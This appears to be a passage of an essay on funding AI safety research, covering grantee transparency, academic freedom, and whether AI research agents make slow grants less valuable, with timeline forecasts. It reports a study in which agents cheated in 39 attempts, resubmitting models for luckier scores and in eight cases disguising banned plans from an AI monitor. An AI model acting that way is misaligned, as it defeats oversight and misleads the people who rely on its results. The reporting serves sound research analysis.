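A funder can pay someone to solve a well-scoped problem without explaining why it wants the answer, but a grantee who knows the purpose can make choices that serve it. Suppose the psychologist studying AI summaries finds that participants are bored and miss most of the omissions. Making the omissions more obvious would give a tidier result, but a psychologist who knew that the funder was worried about AI systems deliberately misleading people would have a reason to keep them subtle. Grantees who know the purpose can also point out that the problem won't serve it, which the funder may have missed.

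Being open about a funder's longtermist motives has drawbacks. Some able people will refuse the money, and others will learn which phrases to put in their next application. Researchers who know what a funder fears may also be quicker to see evidence of it, or may play down results that would disappoint the funder. Publishing the analysis plan before collecting data reduces this risk of bias. The other drawbacks seem worth accepting, because a grantee who later learns the funder's motives from a newspaper has good reason to feel deceived, and colleagues who hear about it may refuse the next grant.

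A funder can explain its reasons for a grant without discussing the distant future. In a call for better tests of AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. It cited an international report's warning that companies were releasing models faster than anyone could evaluate the risks. Anyone could apply, and people with no interest in longtermism could accept that argument. The funder should also explain its longer-term aims when they will affect the grant, for instance if it plans to stop paying once the work no longer applies to much more powerful systems. If part of the reason is too dangerous to share, as Muehlhauser found in a few cases, the funder can at least say that it is leaving something out.

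Academic freedom allows funders to choose which questions they pay for, but not to dictate the answers. Grantees need to be able to publish without the funder's approval, including when they find that a danger is smaller than the funder believed. They should name the funder in their papers. If payment comes in stages, the funder should decide whether to continue based on whether the researchers did the work and whether the question still matters, not on whether it liked the result.

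PhD students need more protection than professors because they have more to lose. The critic of the fellowship wanted funders to tell students plainly that the money was for new approaches to the core problems of alignment, and that journals, conferences and professors could not judge whether they had succeeded. Students could still try to please academics, but should know this was a separate goal. The critic thought this would only suit people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisors, and that it might be unethical to ask this of some students. A funder that wants a student to take that risk should explain it before the student accepts, and could offer an extra year's pay so that the student can produce work that future employers will recognise.

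## Slow grants and fast AI research agents

Clearly scoped problems help outside researchers, and they can also help AI research agents, language models that can read papers, write code and run experiments. If a problem states which system to study and what counts as success, a funder may be able to give it to an agent instead of a professor.

A psychology professor can start from a good question and decide later what to measure, but an AI agent does best when it can score each attempt easily and try again hundreds of times. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed half the time on some software projects that take people years or decades, provided the projects were easy to check and needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the forecast was more like hours or days. Open Philanthropy's unlearning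 test, which counts how many removed facts an attacker can recover, would therefore suit an agent well. Cotra's sandwiching experiments would suit one less well because every trial needs human participants.

A grant to a person achieves less if an AI agent could soon do the same work. The grant's counterfactual effect is then only that the work gets done earlier, and better where the person outperforms the agent.

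### Ten measurable alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared agents with experienced safety researchers on problems of this kind. They chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

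Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent:

1. read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results
2. proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result
3. sent its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model
4. trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor
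5. received a score and began again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0 (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. Agents could not do well by neglecting one benchmark, because a method that closed 75%, 75% and 5% would have a geometric mean of only 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 52%.

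The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed more than 80% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

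The contest was uneven because researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. For deception, the best human idea and the winning method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from repeated trials rather than better ideas. Chen and colleagues did not treat the result as a direct comparison either.

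They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This finding is harder for a funder to discount. A funder who pays outsiders for promising ideas on such problems may be paying for something agents can already find in the published literature.

An agent used about $4 of computing an hour to run the language model, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The $4 leaves out the cost of training the small models. In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated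 alignment researchers* reports that this work cost about $18,000 for 800 hours, or $22 an hour including training. At that rate, the five agents would cost about $700.

The side effects deserve more attention than they get in the headline result. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their tests could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method.

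Chen and colleagues also did the scoping themselves, selecting the failures and checking about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark by hand. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests. An agent given a badly scoped problem will therefore make quick progress on the wrong thing, like the research group that built a popular benchmark and never tested its monitor against a model trying to evade it. There is also no benchmark to give agents for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.

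### How fast the agents are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

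Well-specified tasks are the easiest for a funder to delegate. If the doubled pace lasts, a two-year grant will cover about four years of progress at the old rate, and an agent that could not do the work when the funder wrote the call for proposals may be able to do it before the project ends.

METR's estimate is less informative about research as a whole. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The estimate concerns one company and the capabilities of its models, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment research. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

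### From call to result

The Alignment Project shows how long an academic grant can take even when the funder is in a hurry. Under the timetable in AISI's *How to apply*, applicants would hear by 19 November 2025, less than four months after the call opened. According to a press release reprinted by Granted AI, the British government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the call opened, though some applicants may have heard earlier. The table applies the same intervals to an imaginary call that opens on 1 January 2027, and assumes that projects last one or two years.

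| Step | Alignment Project | Call opening in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| First applications due | 10 September 2025 | 12 February 2027 |
| Full applications due | 15 October 2025 | 19 March 2027 |
| Awards announced | 20 February 2026 | 25 July 2027 |
| One-year projects end | About February 2027 | About July 2028 |
| Two-year projects end | About February 2028 | About July 2029 |

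The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI research to change radically before most of those dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If these forecasts are right, the imaginary call would probably produce its first full results after AI systems had overtaken the people doing the research.

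Forecasts like these can change quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written in August by members of the same group, moved their dates only slightly earlier. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they inferred from METR's report three months later. That report was the largest single reason for the new dates. The forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) had expected full automation of AI research around early 2031. A funder would be unwise to base its whole budget on any one of these dates.

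### Two, five or fifteen years

The value of a slow grant depends on how long people can use the result before AI systems could produce it themselves. If a grant takes seven months from call to award, as in the Alignment Project, the research takes 18 months, and a developer needs another six to test and adopt the result, the whole process takes 31 months. "Advanced AI" here means a system that can replace the best human AI researchers.

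If advanced AI arrives in two years, the result comes seven months too late. A PhD student who started now would still be in training. In that case, the funder should prefer work that takes weeks or months, such as the four-month grants that Shlegeris thought he could approve in about two hours. It could also pay established experts to write tests that agents can use immediately. A late theorem might still be useful, but by then an AI system could probably have proved it for much less money.

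If developers had five years, they could use the result for the last 29 months. A second round that began after the first finished would end just after the five years were up, so the funder would have to start new projects before it knew how the old ones had turned out. Ordinary grants still make sense for questions that do not depend on today's models. Agents will probably take over parts of the work during a grant, so the terms should let researchers use them and move to another question when an agent answers the original one.

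Fifteen years would allow nearly six full rounds. A funder could support PhDs, build up a new discipline and learn from its mistakes. But the extra time helps people who pose new questions more than people who solve scoped ones, because agents can already do some scoped work and will have many more years to improve at it.

A funder who gives a 50% chance to two years, 30% to five and 20% to fifteen should expect the results of a 31-month grant to arrive too late half the time. To match a grant that finishes within a year, those results would have to be about twice as valuable if they arrive in time. Some theoretical work may be that valuable, but another round of experiments on current models probably won't be.

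### Paying for scoping and judgement

Funders could respond by spending less on doing scoped research and more on defining and judging it. In the break-even model, scoping a problem for one grantee cost $400,000 and the research cost $200,000. If agents did that research for the $18,000 that Anthropic's earlier study cost, scoping would be about 96% of the total. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

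Judging the output could become expensive too. At an hour each, reading all 1,601 methods in their study would take one person 40 working weeks and cost about $240,000 at the rate they paid researchers. Nobody needs to read every failed attempt, but someone has to check the most successful methods and whether the benchmark still measures what the funder cares about. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, calls for better tools to inspect agents' work and judge whether it is useful.

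More money won't necessarily produce better judgement. Few people can scope safety problems, and the specialists in *TASTE* barely agreed with one another until they had discussed the proposals. A funder can partly relieve the shortage by paying outsiders to scope problems in their own fields. The psychologist studying AI summaries, for example, could design a realistic test of whether readers notice an omission, and agents could then search for summaries that pass it. A safety specialist would still need to confirm that the test was relevant.

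### What outside experts may still add

The other response is to value outside experts more, because agents will produce a lot of work that somebody has to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that even if no agent is attempting sabotage, automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a system.

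Specialists can help by correcting definitions, as complexity theorists did for stability in the debate protocol. An agent told to prove a theorem from a poor definition might return a flawless proof that is no use to the safety case. A commenter on an online version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gave an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground even though their autopilots met their formal specifications. According to the commenter, it took human-factors researchers from outside engineering to introduce ideas such as "mode confusion", where pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing.

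These examples support paying outsiders to question definitions and assumptions more than they support paying them to prove theorems, since proving a fixed statement is a well-specified task. Agents may also become good at checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using them to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI-produced research. But agents trained in similar ways may share blind spots, in which case a second opinion from another copy of the model would add little.

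Nobody seems to have measured whether outside experts catch errors in AI-produced alignment research that safety specialists and other AI systems miss. A funder could find out in a few months by planting mistakes in a set of papers, some in the proofs and some in the assumptions about real AI systems, and comparing which ones each group finds. At $150 an hour, the $200,000 assumed for one outside grant would pay for about 1,300 hours of checking, or ten hours on each of 130 papers. If the outside experts did well, the funder should recruit them before the need is urgent, because a complexity theorist who has never seen a safety case will need time to learn what the proofs are for.
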